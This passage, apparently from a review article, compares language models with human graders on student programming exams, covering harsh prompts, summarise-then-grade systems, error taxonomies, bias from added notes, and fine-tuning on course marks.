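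A model counted as unusable if its error exceeded about three times the human floor, or 8 marks on the computer-vision exam and 15.7 on the machine-learning exam. With the harsh prompt, 14 of the 17 open-weight models exceeded the limit on the computer-vision exam. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B gave almost every student zero, so their errors of 26 marks are just the class average.

The team then added the two rules separately for three models. The table shows the resulting errors on the computer-vision exam.

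| Model | Neutral prompt | "Harsh" only | Harsh, minimum score | Harsh, no partial credit | Harsh, both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 7.49 | 9.37 | 15.55 | 12.92 | 20.26 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 3.66 | 5.62 | 10.33 | 26.04 | 26.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.31 | 8.46 | 23.45 | 26.04 | 26.04 |

The two rules caused most of the added error, and the word "harsh" caused little by itself. Mistral-Small-24B's error was still 25.05 when the prompt called it a fair teaching assistant but kept both rules. Two other demanding prompts, which asked for rigour or exactness but had neither rule, each pushed only 2 of 13 open-weight models over the limit.

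This experiment mainly tests how a model handles instructions. The students' code, the rubric and the reference solution were the same under both prompts, and one extra sentence can't have changed what Mistral-Small-24B knows about Python. The rule about partial credit does require some knowledge of code, since the model must judge a program without running it and decide whether it would run. But uncertainty about the code can't explain a zero for an entire class in which the average mark was 74%.

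The written explanations are even better evidence, because they show that a model sometimes found merit in an answer and still gave it zero. The team read two code-specialised models' explanations for the zeros the models gave on the first question. Of these, 20% of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's and 43% of Qwen3-Coder-30B's listed parts of the answer that deserved marks. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B gave 0 to one student who had received 12 out of 12 from both human graders, even though its explanation listed parts worth 10 marks.

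The model may be following one instruction for the explanation and another for the score, because the rubric awards partial credit and the new rule forbids it. If so, removing the breakdown should ease the conflict. With the harsh prompt, however, removing it increased the error for all five models tested on the computer-vision exam, by up to 6.4 marks. The breakdown may have been keeping the scores above zero. The cause remains unclear because the rubric was still in the prompt, so the conflict was never fully removed.

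The code-specialised models did not cope worse with such instructions, contrary to what one would expect from Tseng and colleagues' claim. On the computer-vision exam, five of the seven code-specialised models went over the limit, compared with nine of the ten general-purpose ones. If the kind of model made no difference, a split at least this favourable to the code-specialised models would occur by chance about 36% of the time.

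On the machine-learning exam, the harsh prompt pushed four models over the limit, all of them general-purpose. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite had been over it even with the neutral prompt, which leaves six code-specialised models that could have crossed. The chance of all four being general-purpose by luck is about 12%. Averages calculated from the paper's tables point the same way:

| Exam | Kind of model | Average MAE, neutral | Average MAE, harsh |
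|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | Code-specialised | 5.1 | 13.6 |
| Vision | General-purpose | 4.5 | 15.9 |
| Machine learning | Code-specialised | 8.9 | 8.7 |
| Machine learning | General-purpose | 8.8 | 12.9 |

Who made the model explains this at least as well as the extra code training does, because all but one of the code-specialised models are Qwen's and no Qwen model of either kind gave nearly everyone zero. Among the Qwen models alone, the general-purpose ones were more accurate instead. With the harsh prompt, the two general-purpose models had an average error of 8.6 marks on one exam and 5.3 on the other, against 13.9 and 8.7 for the six code-specialised ones. But those two models are larger than most of the others, so this comparison doesn't settle the question either.

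The harsh prompt made seven of the 17 models more accurate on the machine-learning exam, three of them code-specialised and four general-purpose. Almost all the models had graded that exam too generously, and for these seven the prompt offset part of the excess. Qwen3-Coder-30B's error roughly halved, from 11.12 to 5.58. These gains might mislead a teacher who tried the prompt only on that exam.

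None of the strongest closed models went over the limit with the harsh prompt. On the computer-vision exam, the error rose from 1.86 to 2.75 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 2.43 to 4.43 for GPT-5.5, and from 3.54 to 5.17 for Claude Opus 5. These models became stricter but kept grading. They are general-purpose, but so are Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B.

Habibullah and colleagues also tried to improve four of the models' grading by having them grade one rubric item at a time, on the first 100 students. This helped only GLM-4-32B, whose error fell from 8.90 to 5.01. Llama-3.1-8B withheld marks on every item, just as it had on every question. In the experiment by Pathak and colleagues, dividing the rubric into small pieces didn't make the grades more reasonable either.

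### Describing the program in words first

A different approach is to turn the code into ordinary language, so the grader can compare two texts. Lewis and Chen, in *How Effective Are LLM-Implemented Autograders for Programming Assignments Compared to Human Graders?*, built such a system with Llama 3.1 8B.

The system first checks that the program compiles and runs, and that the student hasn't just handed in the starter code. It then splits the program into pieces, usually classes or methods, and the model summarises each piece with the assignment and the rubric in view. In the same session, the model answers yes or no to whether the program meets each criterion. For every yes, it rates the quality of the work from 1 to 3 and how much of the criterion the work covers, also from 1 to 3. Ordinary arithmetic turns these answers into a mark out of 100:

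$\text{mark} = \frac{100}{6N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} i_j\,(l_j + t_j)$

N is the number of criteria, $i_j$ is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, $l_j$ is the quality rating and $t_j$ is the coverage rating. A criterion marked yes earns at least a third of its marks, and one with a quality of 3 and a coverage of 2 earns five sixths.

Lewis and Chen tested the system on Java programs from a public dataset of 400 student submissions, each marked by four people. In the test set, 70% of the system's marks fell between the lowest and highest human mark. The human graders disagreed so much that a mark could easily fall within this range.

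They also compared rankings with Kendall's tau. Leaving ties aside, this is the share of pairs of students that two graders put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau ranged from 0.15 to 0.26 between the system and each of the four human graders, and from 0.10 to 0.48 across the six pairs of human graders. After conversion to letter grades, agreement ranged from 0.38 to 0.49 between the system and the humans, and from 0.21 to 0.54 between humans.

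The system was roughly as consistent with the graders as some of them were with one another. The study never had the same model grade the code directly, so the results don't show whether the summaries helped. The model also answered the questions in the same session where it had read the code, so it may have used the code as well as the summary.

CoCoA, the method in *Code Comprehension then Auditing for Unsupervised LLM Evaluation* (2024), also has a model explain the program before the audit. The explainer gets the problem and the code, and writes at one of two levels of detail. The simpler explanation covers only what the program is trying to achieve. The more detailed one covers the algorithm and its assumptions, and traces examples through the code as written. At both levels, the model is prompted to describe the program faithfully, even if the logic is wrong, and not to criticise it.

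That last instruction matters because a model given the task may describe the program the student meant to write. A natural summary of student B's program from the first section, whose loop stopped too early, would be "adds up all the factors of n except n". That is false, and a grader who saw only the summary would give full marks. CoCoA's detailed explanation could reveal the mistake, but only if the explainer works out that the loop stops at 5 when n is 12. Turning code into words therefore moves the work of understanding the code into the first step.

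Student A's mistake is different. An accurate summary would be "adds up all the factors of n, including n", and a grader comparing this with the assignment would see the error at once. The second step then requires almost nothing but reading comprehension.

If a system like this did beat direct grading, the reason could be the plain-language summary or just splitting the job into two steps. In *StepGrade*, Akyash, Azar and Kamali (2025) split the job but still had the grader read the code. GPT-4 graded functionality, then code quality, then efficiency, and each later prompt included the code and the earlier evaluations. On 30 Python assignments, its grades were closer to the experts' than when it was given a single ordinary prompt. This suggests that separate steps can help without a plain-language summary, but the improvement may also have come from the instructions in the three prompts,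 which were more detailed than a short request for a grade would be.

Separating these explanations would require at least three graders built on the same model: one that grades the code directly, one that takes notes on the code and then grades with the code still in view, and one that summarises the code and then grades from the summary alone. Researchers could then compare the two kinds of model by using Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Coder for the two steps of the third grader, in all four combinations. If Tseng and colleagues are right about reading comprehension, the general-purpose model should help most in the second step, where the grader compares the summary with the task and the rubric. If the choice of model matters mainly in the first step, working out what the code does is the harder part.

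## What graders get wrong

Tseng and colleagues include one sample of CodEv's feedback, which the general-purpose Llama 3.1 70B wrote about a C program that checks for cyclic quadrilaterals. The program reads four angles and stops with an error message if the input isn't four positive integers. Otherwise it prints YES if the first and third angles add up to 180 degrees and so do the second and fourth.

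One complaint in the feedback is that the program "lacks a prompt for re-input when an error occurs". The paper gives only a one-line summary of the task, "Determine if four given angles form a cyclic quadrilateral", which doesn't mention bad input. The full assignment may have mentioned it, but according to the same feedback, the code "fully meets the requirements specified in the problem statement". The model therefore seems to have added its own requirement, although the feedback summarises ten runs and the two remarks may come from different ones. If the model did add the requirement, this is a reading error, because comparing the complaint with the assignment would be enough to correct it.

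The feedback also wrongly casts doubt on whether opposite angles adding up to 180 degrees are enough to make a quadrilateral cyclic. If the fourth corner lay inside the circle through the other three, its angle would be too large for the sum to be 180, and if it lay outside, its angle would be too small. Settling this requires some knowledge of geometry, so rereading the assignment or tracing the program would not be enough. Extra training on code is unlikely to help with that, and in Qwen2.5-Coder's case it came with a loss of general knowledge.

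A third complaint, that the program mishandles numbers that aren't integers, is mostly wrong. If one of the first three angles is 90.5, C's `scanf` stops at the decimal point and fails to read the next integer, so the program reports an error. The program accepts a decimal only in the last angle. To see this, a grader has to work out what the code does.

The feedback may also miss a real problem. The program prints NO for the angles 80, 100, 90 and 90. If the angles can come in any order, it should accept them, because they form a cyclic quadrilateral when the 80 and the 100 are opposite each other.

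These examples suggest a way to sort grading errors, by what it would take to correct them.

| What failed | What would correct it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the task | Rereading the assignment | Demanding a second chance to enter the angles |
| Applying the criteria | Rereading the rubric or grading instructions | Rejecting a program as slow when the only question is whether it is correct |
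| Working out the code | Tracing or running the program | Overlooking that the program rejects most decimals |
| Subject knowledge | Knowing or looking up a fact | Doubting the rule about opposite angles |

The errors in the first two rows are failures of reading comprehension. If Tseng and colleagues are right that reading comprehension matters more than programming knowledge, these errors should be common, and code-specialised models should make more of them than general-purpose models.

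### Rejecting correct programs

Language models often invent faults when they grade code. In *Evaluating Language Models for Generating and Judging Programming Feedback*, Koutcheme, Hellas and colleagues (2024) had eight general-purpose models explain the bugs in 57 incorrect Python programs, each with one known bug. GPT-4o correctly explained the real bug in 98% of the programs, but avoided mentioning irrelevant or nonexistent bugs in only 44%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 70% and 4%. A grader like this would usually find the real mistake but also take off marks for irrelevant or nonexistent ones.

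Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, tested the same tendency on correct code. They paired a correct program with a buggy one for each of more than 700 programming tasks from three benchmarks, and had five general-purpose models decide whether each program met the task description. With one prompt, the models had to answer only yes or no. With the longest, they also had to explain every no and then fix the code. The table shows the results for HumanEval, in percent.

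| Model | Correct programs rejected: verdict only | Correct programs rejected: explain and fix | Buggy programs accepted: verdict only | Buggy programs accepted: explain and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 | 36.0 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4o | 26.2 | 73.2 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 | 34.1 | 8.5 | 5.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 (24B) | 35.9 | 48.8 | 6.7 | 4.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 | 84.1 | 17.1 | 6.1 |

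On MBPP, another set of short Python tasks, the models rejected 35% to 75% of the correct programs under the short prompt and 40% to 88% under the long one. MBPP's descriptions are often a single sentence, so vague descriptions may have caused some of these rejections.

One might expect explanations to make a model more careful. But the long prompt put the verdict first, so the model had already answered by the time it wrote its reasons. What changed was mainly how readily it said no. A standard measure from signal detection theory separates this from the ability to tell good programs from bad ones:

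$d' = z(\text{share of correct programs accepted}) - z(\text{share of buggy programs accepted})$

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, and a d′ of 0 means the model can't distinguish the two kinds of program. The d′ calculated from the table stays at 2.0 for Gemini under both prompts, and goes from 2.6 to 2.9 for Claude, from 1.9 to 1.7 for Mistral and from 0.8 to 0.5 for Llama. These changes are small for a sample of 164 pairs of programs. GPT-4o's d′ is undefined under the long prompt because it accepted no buggy programs. So the models distinguished the two kinds of program about as well as before but graded more harshly, much as the KAUST models did under the harsh prompt.

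These models are no longer the newest, but the Verilog experiment described earlier found the same problem in some current ones.

### The reasons models give

Jin and Chen also sorted the models' main reasons for 4,190 false rejections.

| Main reason given | Share of false rejections |
|---|---|
| The program's logic is wrong or lacks a step | 48.2% |
| The program breaks a requirement that the task doesn't contain | 14.1% |
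| The program goes wrong at a boundary, such as < instead of ≤ | 13.2% |
| The program breaks a requirement that the model has misread | 11.7% |
| Other reasons | 12.8% |

Claims about logic and boundaries make up 61% of the total, and added and misread requirements make up 26%. If we count the first group as misreadings of the code and the second as misreadings of the task, the figures taken at face value show these models misreading code more than twice as often as tasks.

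The split is hard to draw clearly, because a model that reports a missing step may have misread the code or assumed a requirement that isn't in the task. The tasks were also short, and a model has many more chances to misread something in a long exam prompt with a rubric.

All five models were also general-purpose. If such models are good at reading but have less knowledge of code, as Tseng and colleagues believe, most of their errors should be about code. But that would also happen if code were harder for every model. To tell these explanations apart, we would need the same count of errors for code-specialised models, which Jin and Chen did not test.

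Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest of the five models, added requirements most often, accounting for 217 of the 589 cases. This fits the idea that small models in particular have trouble sticking to the task.

Misapplied criteria seem to be less common. Crupi and colleagues examined a sample of wrong verdicts by hand and found that some models had rejected correct functions for being inefficient, although they were asked only about correctness. Jin and Chen found that complaints about speed and style were rare. But graders have far fewer chances to make this kind of error when answering a yes-or-no question about correctness than when using a rubric with partial credit. The KAUST models, for example, listed an answer's merits under such a rubric and then gave it zero.

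### Do harder questions cause more errors?

In their study of a Linux exam, Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues sorted the questions into four levels. Level 1 covers commands that only display information, such as `ls`. Level 2 covers basic changes, such as creating or copying files. Level 3 covers permissions and chains of commands, and level 4 covers system management, such as stopping a process. The table gives the intraclass correlation between the models' and the instructors' marks.

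| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.894 | 0.836 | 0.849 | 0.865 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 0.894 | 0.888 | 0.880 | 0.883 |
| GLM 5 | 0.858 | 0.814 | 0.850 | 0.853 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.833 | 0.872 | 0.846 | 0.820 |
| **Average with rubric** | 0.870 | 0.853 | 0.856 | 0.855 |
| **Average without rubric** | 0.834 | 0.750 | 0.790 | 0.836 |

The table doesn't support the team's conclusion that agreement "declined consistently" as the level rose. With the rubric, average agreement falls by less than 0.02 from level 1 to level 2 and then stays flat. Without it, agreement is lowest at level 2 and as high at level 4 as at level 1.

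So there is hardly any decline for harder reading or harder technical content to explain. The levels wouldn't separate those two causes anyway, because a question's level is the higher of two ratings, one for how much thought the command takes and one for how much it can change on the system. A short command that is easy to check can reach level 4 just because it is risky.

The dip at level 2 may simply reflect how the models graded paths and filenames. When the team read individual answers, they found that the models often took marks off for a path or filename that differed from the model solution, even when the student had correctly created that file in an earlier question. Level 2 covers creating and moving files, so this error could plausibly have contributed to the dip, though the team doesn't report how often it occurred at each level. A model that was better at reading answers might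 still have made the error, because the prompt for each question didn't include the student's earlier answers.

### Comments that sway the verdict

Text that does not affect whether a program works can also influence a grader, as the misleading comments did in the later version of CodeJudgeBench.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) tested a related influence on both kinds of model. They took pairs of correct and incorrect programs from CodeJudgeBench and added a short note about each program to the prompt, outside the code. One note described the first program's author as communicating in a confident, constructive tone, and the second's as hesitant. The judges saw each pair in both orders, so a judge that ignored order and notes would choose the first program about half the time. The table shows how often each model chose the first program in code generation, calculated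 from the paper's accuracy figures.

| Description of the first program | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B (code-specialised) | Qwen3-4B (general-purpose) |
|---|---|---|
| No note | 58% | 46% |
| Confident, constructive tone | 92% | 55% |
| Refined revision | 85% | 56% |
| In line with an expert handbook | 77% | 50% |
| Long, highly detailed response | 29% | 39% |

The notes shifted the choices of the code-specialised model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, by 63 percentage points and those of the general-purpose model, Qwen3-4B, by 17. This gap doesn't establish that code training makes a model easier to sway, because Qwen2.5-Coder-3B was close to guessing to begin with. Averaged over both orders, it was right 53% of the time without notes, against 71% for Qwen3-4B. When Zhao and colleagues gave each model the same pairs twice, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B repeated its choice 59% of the time and Qwen3-4B 84%.

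A judge that can't tell which program works has little to judge by except the notes. Qwen3-4B's results support this explanation. The note about a confident tone made it choose the first program about 2 percentage points more often on easy pairs and about 11 points more often on hard pairs. This suggests that a model that understood the code better would be harder to sway, whatever its training. Qwen3-4B is also newer, slightly larger and a reasoning model, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of specialising in code.

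The general-purpose model, Qwen3-4B, was much less reliable at giving a verdict. It gave a usable answer in 49% of the code-generation cases, compared with 99% for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. Often it kept writing until it reached the output limit, or began solving the programming problem itself. If a missing verdict counts as wrong, Qwen3-4B was right in roughly 35% of all cases and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B in 52%. In MapCoder-Lite, by contrast, the code-specialised model did worse on format failures. Still, a missing mark is easier for a teacher to notice than a wrong one, and the teacher can then run the model again.

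One example in *Bias in the Loop* also shows why a model's stated reasons are weak evidence of what went wrong. Without notes, Qwen3-4B rejected the correct program, saying it might miss the best solution, and chose a slower one. When a note credited the correct program with step-by-step reasoning, the model chose that program and praised its efficiency. The printed excerpts of its explanations never mention the note, so a researcher sorting errors by explanation would have recorded a change of mind about correctness and speed. This is a single pair, and the verdict might have changed on a second run even without the note. But the same doubt about explanations applies to Jin and Chen's counts, where every explanation came after the verdict.

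### What developers value and models don't

Some disagreements between people and models aren't about facts. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) compared the judgments of 13 judges with the choices developers made while working. The developers had chosen between two code completions, two edits or two chat answers, and there were about 500 pairs of each. The judges included general-purpose and judge-tuned models but no code-specialised ones.

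The best judge matched the developers' choices in 68% of completions, 56% of edits and 67% of chat answers, even counting only verdicts that stayed the same when the order of the options was swapped. On 30 examples of each kind, the majority of a group of human annotators matched the original developer's choice in 83%, 67% and 70% of cases, respectively.

To find the reasons for the disagreements, the team had a language model compare the two options in each pair on criteria such as clarity and error handling. They then fitted one statistical model to the developers' choices and one to each judge's, and compared how much weight each criterion carried. The judges gave too little weight to clarity in both completions and edits, and too much to whether completions worked as intended. In chat, they favoured longer explanations of the code, while developers preferred shorter answers with more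 detail specific to their problem.

These are differences in how graders apply the criteria, and a rubric can limit their effect on marks. Under CodEv's rubric, for example, a model that gives too little weight to clarity can misjudge readability by at most 10 marks. But the rubric doesn't define readable code, so two graders can both follow it and still disagree about those 10 marks.

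## Training a model to grade

A developer can train a language model further on code (as with Qwen2.5-Coder), on examples of evaluation, or on the marks that teachers gave in a particular course. A model trained on examples of evaluation learns to tell good programs from bad ones by seeing many of each, mostly written by other models. A model trained on a course's marks can also learn how harshly its teachers mark and where they give partial credit. Training on course marks has improved grading most clearly so far, though the evidence comes mainly from one experiment.

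### Five models trained on exam marks

Habibullah and colleagues trained five small open-weight models on the two KAUST exams. Qwen3-Coder-30B and two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder are code-specialised. Llama-3.1-8B and Google's Gemma-4-E4B (about 4 billion parameters) are general-purpose.

The team set aside a fifth of the students for testing. The rest supplied about 3,900 training examples, each pairing one student's answer to one question with the average of the two graders' marks. The models learned to return only a score and any bonus marks, with no explanation.

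The team trained the model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the model's parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. For a large table of parameters W, the adapter consists of two thin tables, B and A, and the model uses W plus a multiple of their product BA. At the team's setting, the adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 table has less than 1% as many numbers as the table.

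Each model got three adapters, one for each exam and one for both together. The table shows the mean absolute error on the test students.

| Model | Vision exam: untrained | Vision exam: trained on the other exam | Vision exam: trained on both | Machine-learning exam: untrained | Machine-learning exam: trained on the other exam | Machine-learning exam: trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
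| **Code-specialised** | | | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 6.60 | 3.22 | 1.84 | 6.48 | 6.37 | 3.40 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 4.06 | 3.29 | 1.89 | 7.70 | 5.41 | 3.29 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 4.76 | 2.59 | 1.75 | 8.60 | 5.22 | 3.45 |
| **General-purpose** | | | | | | |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 4.29 | 3.79 | 1.88 | 4.66 | 4.79 | 3.53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.99 | 4.95 | 2.01 | 12.30 | 5.02 | 3.37 |
| **Human floor** | 2.83 | 2.83 | 2.83 | 5.19 | 5.19 | 5.19 |

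When trained on both exams, all five models had errors well below the human floor. Large errors also became rare. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B was more than 10 marks off for 43 of the 114 computer-vision students. After training, no model was that far off for more than one student.

The team also trained the models to break each score down by task, using breakdowns from Gemini 3 Flash as examples. Compared with training on the marks alone, this gave a slightly higher average error on the computer-vision exam (2.01 against 1.87) and a clearly higher one on the machine-learning exam (4.15 against 3.41). The breakdowns therefore didn't help, but Gemini may have graded differently from the graders.

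### Comparison with a third grader

An error below the floor doesn't prove that a model grades better than a person, so Habibullah and colleagues also applied the fairer test from the first section. For each student, they calculated d, the model's mean distance from the two graders' marks minus the gap between those marks.

This has a simpler form. If the model's mark M lies between the graders' marks, G₁ and G₂, its distances from them add up to the gap, and d is minus half that gap. Every mark outside the range adds 1. So

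d = e − ½|G₁ − G₂|

where e is how far M falls outside the range. Suppose the graders give 22 and 28. A model that gives 25 gets d = −3, and one that gives 20 gets 2 − 3 = −1. If both graders give 25 and the model gives 23, d is +2. A third person who graded just like the other two would average zero over many students.

The models trained on both exams averaged between −0.39 and −0.56 on the computer-vision exam and between −0.94 and −1.13 on the machine-learning exam. By the simpler formula, their marks fell outside the graders' range by an average of about 1 mark on the computer-vision exam and 1.6 on the machine-learning exam. In nine of the ten cases, the result was significantly better than a human grader's. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B on the computer-vision exam, where its result did not differ significantly from a human grader's.

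"Better" here means more consistent with these graders, not necessarily more correct. The models learned from averages of two marks, so they learned a kind of consensus, whereas each grader has individual habits. The team also split the students only once and trained each adapter only once, and two of the nine results barely reached significance.

### New exams and harsh prompts

Training on one exam usually helped on the other. After training on machine-learning answers alone, the average error on the computer-vision exam fell from 5.54 to 3.57, and Qwen3-Coder-30B's error fell below the human floor. After training on computer-vision answers alone, the average error on the machine-learning exam fell from 7.95 to 5.36. Gemma-4-E4B, which had been the best untrained model on that exam, was the only one that got worse, and only slightly. A course in another subject could be a harder test of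 whether the training transfers.

Training also left the models almost unaffected by the harsh prompt that had made many grades inaccurate. Before training, that prompt raised Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's error on the computer-vision exam from 4.06 to 23.81. After training on both exams, its error was 1.89 with the neutral prompt and 1.85 with the harsh one. None of the three demanding prompts raised any of the five trained models' error by more than 0.32 marks on either exam.

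A lenient prompt still had some effect, especially on Qwen3-Coder-30B, whose error on the machine-learning exam rose from 3.45 to 5.26.

This stability could mean that the models had learned to give little weight to the description of the grader at the start of the prompt. That would make them more reliable without improving their reading comprehension, and a teacher who wanted stricter marking might not be able to get it by changing the prompt. The models probably still used the rubric to some extent, since they improved on an exam with a different one. Giving them an altered rubric would show how much they use it.

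Habibullah and colleagues also tried to reduce the errors caused by the harsh prompt without training. They had four models grade the first 100 computer-vision students under both the harsh and the neutral prompt, then had each model settle the differences between its own two sets of grades. This took three calls per question and only brought the errors back to roughly the neutral level. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, for example, ended with an error of 9.29, compared with 8.02 under the neutral prompt alone.

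### What the marks supplied

Before training, the five models' errors differed by up to 3.9 marks on the computer-vision exam and 7.6 on the machine-learning exam. After training, they differed by about 0.25 on both. The code-specialised models' average errors had been about 1 mark lower than the general-purpose models' on each exam, but this lead shrank to about 0.1. The models must therefore have differed mainly in something they could learn from a few thousand example marks.

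The leading candidate is calibration, which means setting marks at the graders' level. The untrained models' biases ranged from 5.9 marks too harsh to 9.5 too generous, while the trained models were all less than 1 mark too generous. A model has no information about a particular course's standard unless someone supplies it. The 18 untrained models that Jukiewicz tested, for instance, agreed much more closely with one another than with the teachers.

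But a constant correction can't explain all of the improvement, because removing a constant bias lowers a model's error by at most the size of the bias. Before training, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B had an error of 3.51 across the whole computer-vision class and was 1.16 marks too harsh on average, so correcting its totals would have left an error of at least 2.35. Training lowered the error to 1.89 on the test students, whom the untrained model had graded less accurately than the class as a whole.

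Llama-3.1-8B, which had given most computer-vision students similar marks, changed even more. After training, the five models' standard deviations were between 7.3 and 7.5, close to the graders' 8.0. Adding the same number to every mark can't widen the spread. Llama may already have ranked the students well but given them marks that were too close together, in which case spreading those marks out would have been enough. Otherwise, training made its marks reflect differences between answers that they hadn't reflected before.

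The transfer between exams is also hard to explain as a constant shift in marks. The untrained models tended to be too harsh on the computer-vision exam and too generous on the machine-learning exam. If training on the first exam had only led them to add marks, they should have done worse on the second, but four of the five did better. Learning to use more of the scale would help on both exams, which fits the earlier suggestion that untrained models avoid extreme marks.

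Noise in the human marks may make the models look more similar after training than they are. If two graders' errors are independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, their average mark differs from the ideal mark by half their usual disagreement. That is about 1.4 marks on the computer-vision exam and 2.6 on the machine-learning exam, so even a perfect grader would appear to make errors of that size. The trained models' errors were not much larger, which made differences between the models hard to detect. Using more graders per script would make those differences easier to detect.

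Llama and Gemma didn't finish ahead, as they should have if grading depended mainly on reading comprehension and general-purpose models were better at it. Training on the same rubrics might have made up for weaker reading in the other models, so results on the exam the models hadn't trained on are a fairer comparison. When that was the computer-vision exam, the code-specialised models averaged 3.0 and the general-purpose ones 4.4. When it was the machine-learning exam, the averages were 5.7 and 4.9. With so few models, neither difference is strong evidence that one kind of model grades better than the other.

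### Other models trained on student work

Havare, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *A Code Comprehension Benchmark for Large Language Models for Code*, also trained both kinds of model. They used 3,725 submissions from an introductory course at IIT Bombay, which teaching assistants and instructors had rated on 210 criteria. This seems to be the same collection on which Codestral reached 86% accuracy in the study described earlier. They combined training on the ratings with other tasks, such as answering questions about code, fixing bugs, or choosing the better of two students' programs.

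| Model | Kind | Starting accuracy | Accuracy after combined training |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | General-purpose reasoning | 70% | 76% to 83% |
| Codestral-22B | Code-specialised | 86% | 82% to 88% |
| Granite-8B | Code-specialised | 68% | 76% to 77% |

The ranges cover the different extra tasks. Training helped the two models that started low, while Codestral gained at most 2 points and sometimes got worse. Codestral still had the highest accuracy, although QwQ-32B is larger and can reason at length. This study therefore doesn't support the idea that general-purpose models grade better.

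The source of the gains is unclear. The paper presents the first figures as starting points, but one passage suggests that the models may already have trained on the ratings when those figures were measured. The ratings alone could account for most of the improvement if the models had not yet trained on them, but otherwise more of it came from the extra tasks.

A few thousand graded submissions are not enough if the model is too weak. In *Leveraging BART to Assess CS1 C++ Programming Assignments using Rubric-based Criteria*, Rainey and Roberts (2026) trained BART and T5, two much older and smaller language models, on 2,404 C++ submissions. Their best version was off by an average of 11.3 marks out of 100. The trained KAUST models were off by about 5% of the scale, but the comparison is rough because the courses differ and the C++ study doesn't report how much human graders disagree with each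 other.

Including the rubric lowered BART's error from 12.67 to 11.83 with one way of labelling the grades and from 13.18 to 11.97 with another. BART may have improved without understanding the criteria, because all submissions for an assignment share a rubric. A model could use the rubric to identify the assignment and learn which assignments usually get high marks.

Rainey and Roberts argue for training on a course's own work because general-purpose models tend to judge beginners by professional standards. For example, introductory C++ courses often require the line `using namespace std`, which professional programmers usually avoid. They also cite *BeGrading*, a 2025 study by Yousef and colleagues, for the finding that AI graders mark more harshly than people. But Rainey and Roberts didn't have a large general-purpose model grade the same submissions, so their results don't show that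 BART graded more like the teachers than such a model would.

Their review of earlier work repeats the claim that general-purpose models can outperform code-specific ones. They cite Codev-Bench, a code completion benchmark, for this, but may have meant CodEv, the study by Tseng and colleagues.

Training can also improve written feedback. *Humanizing Automated Programming Feedback* (2025) describes training two small general-purpose models, Llama 3 8B and Phi-3, on comments written by students. Although some of those comments were wrong, the trained models gave more accurate feedback than the same models did with only a carefully designed prompt.

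### Models trained to judge code in general

Most models trained to evaluate code are reward models, which give each answer a single number. Developers use those numbers to train other models or to pick the best of several answers. Many reward models learn from pairs in which one program is better, by way of this formula:

$P(\text{A is better than B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two programs. If A scores 2 points more than B, the formula gives A an 88% chance of being better. Training adjusts the scores so that the better program in each pair gets a high probability of being better. Only the difference matters, so scores of 3 and 1 mean the same as 103 and 101. A teacher would still have to convert the scores into marks, the kind of calibration that the KAUST models learned directly.

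AceCodeRM, which did little better than chance on CodeJudgeBench, learned from programs written by GPT-4o. Two newer projects trained on different data. For *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) started with 24,000 programming problems that had reliable tests. They collected a model's attempts at these problems and paired programs that passed every test with programs that failed at least one. They also used programs written for a different problem as bad examples, so the grader had to check whether the code matched the task.

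*Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) trained models on more than 350,000 pairs of code examples in eight programming languages. Many pairs came from changes programmers made to real projects, with the improved code as the better example. The pairs cover correctness, speed, memory use, readability and security. Before this stage, the models trained on about 110,000 broader preferences, some of them about ordinary text.

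Paul and colleagues compared these models with general-purpose reward models on about 8,900 new pairs. The table shows how often some of the models gave the better program the higher score.

| Reward model | Correctness | Readability | All five criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained for code** | | | |
| AceCodeRM-7B | 82.5% | 59.4% | 71.1% |
| AceCodeRM-32B | 73.7% | 46.4% | 63.0% |
| CodeScaler-8B | 87.4% | 73.5% | 79.1% |
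| Themis-RM-8B | 91.8% | 86.1% | 89.8% |
| **General-purpose** | | | |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-8B | 87.3% | 75.1% | 80.0% |
| Athene-RM-70B | 87.7% | 75.5% | 81.2% |

AceCodeRM did worse than both general-purpose models, CodeScaler was about level with them, and Themis did better. Training a model to judge code therefore isn't enough to make it better than a general-purpose model. The choice of training examples also matters a lot, especially for criteria other than correctness.

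Themis had an advantage because its makers built part of the test with the same method they used for the training data, although they took the code from different projects.

Further experiments with Themis are more informative because they changed one part of the training at a time. An 8-billion-parameter model trained only on correctness pairs scored 90.3% on correctness but 62.3% on readability. Leaving out the stage with general preferences lowered the average over all criteria from 87.2% to 85.1%, in a version that also used a simpler training objective. Leaving out the written description of each criterion also lowered the average by about 2 points. General preferences and written criteria therefore helped, but far less than examples of the quality being judged.

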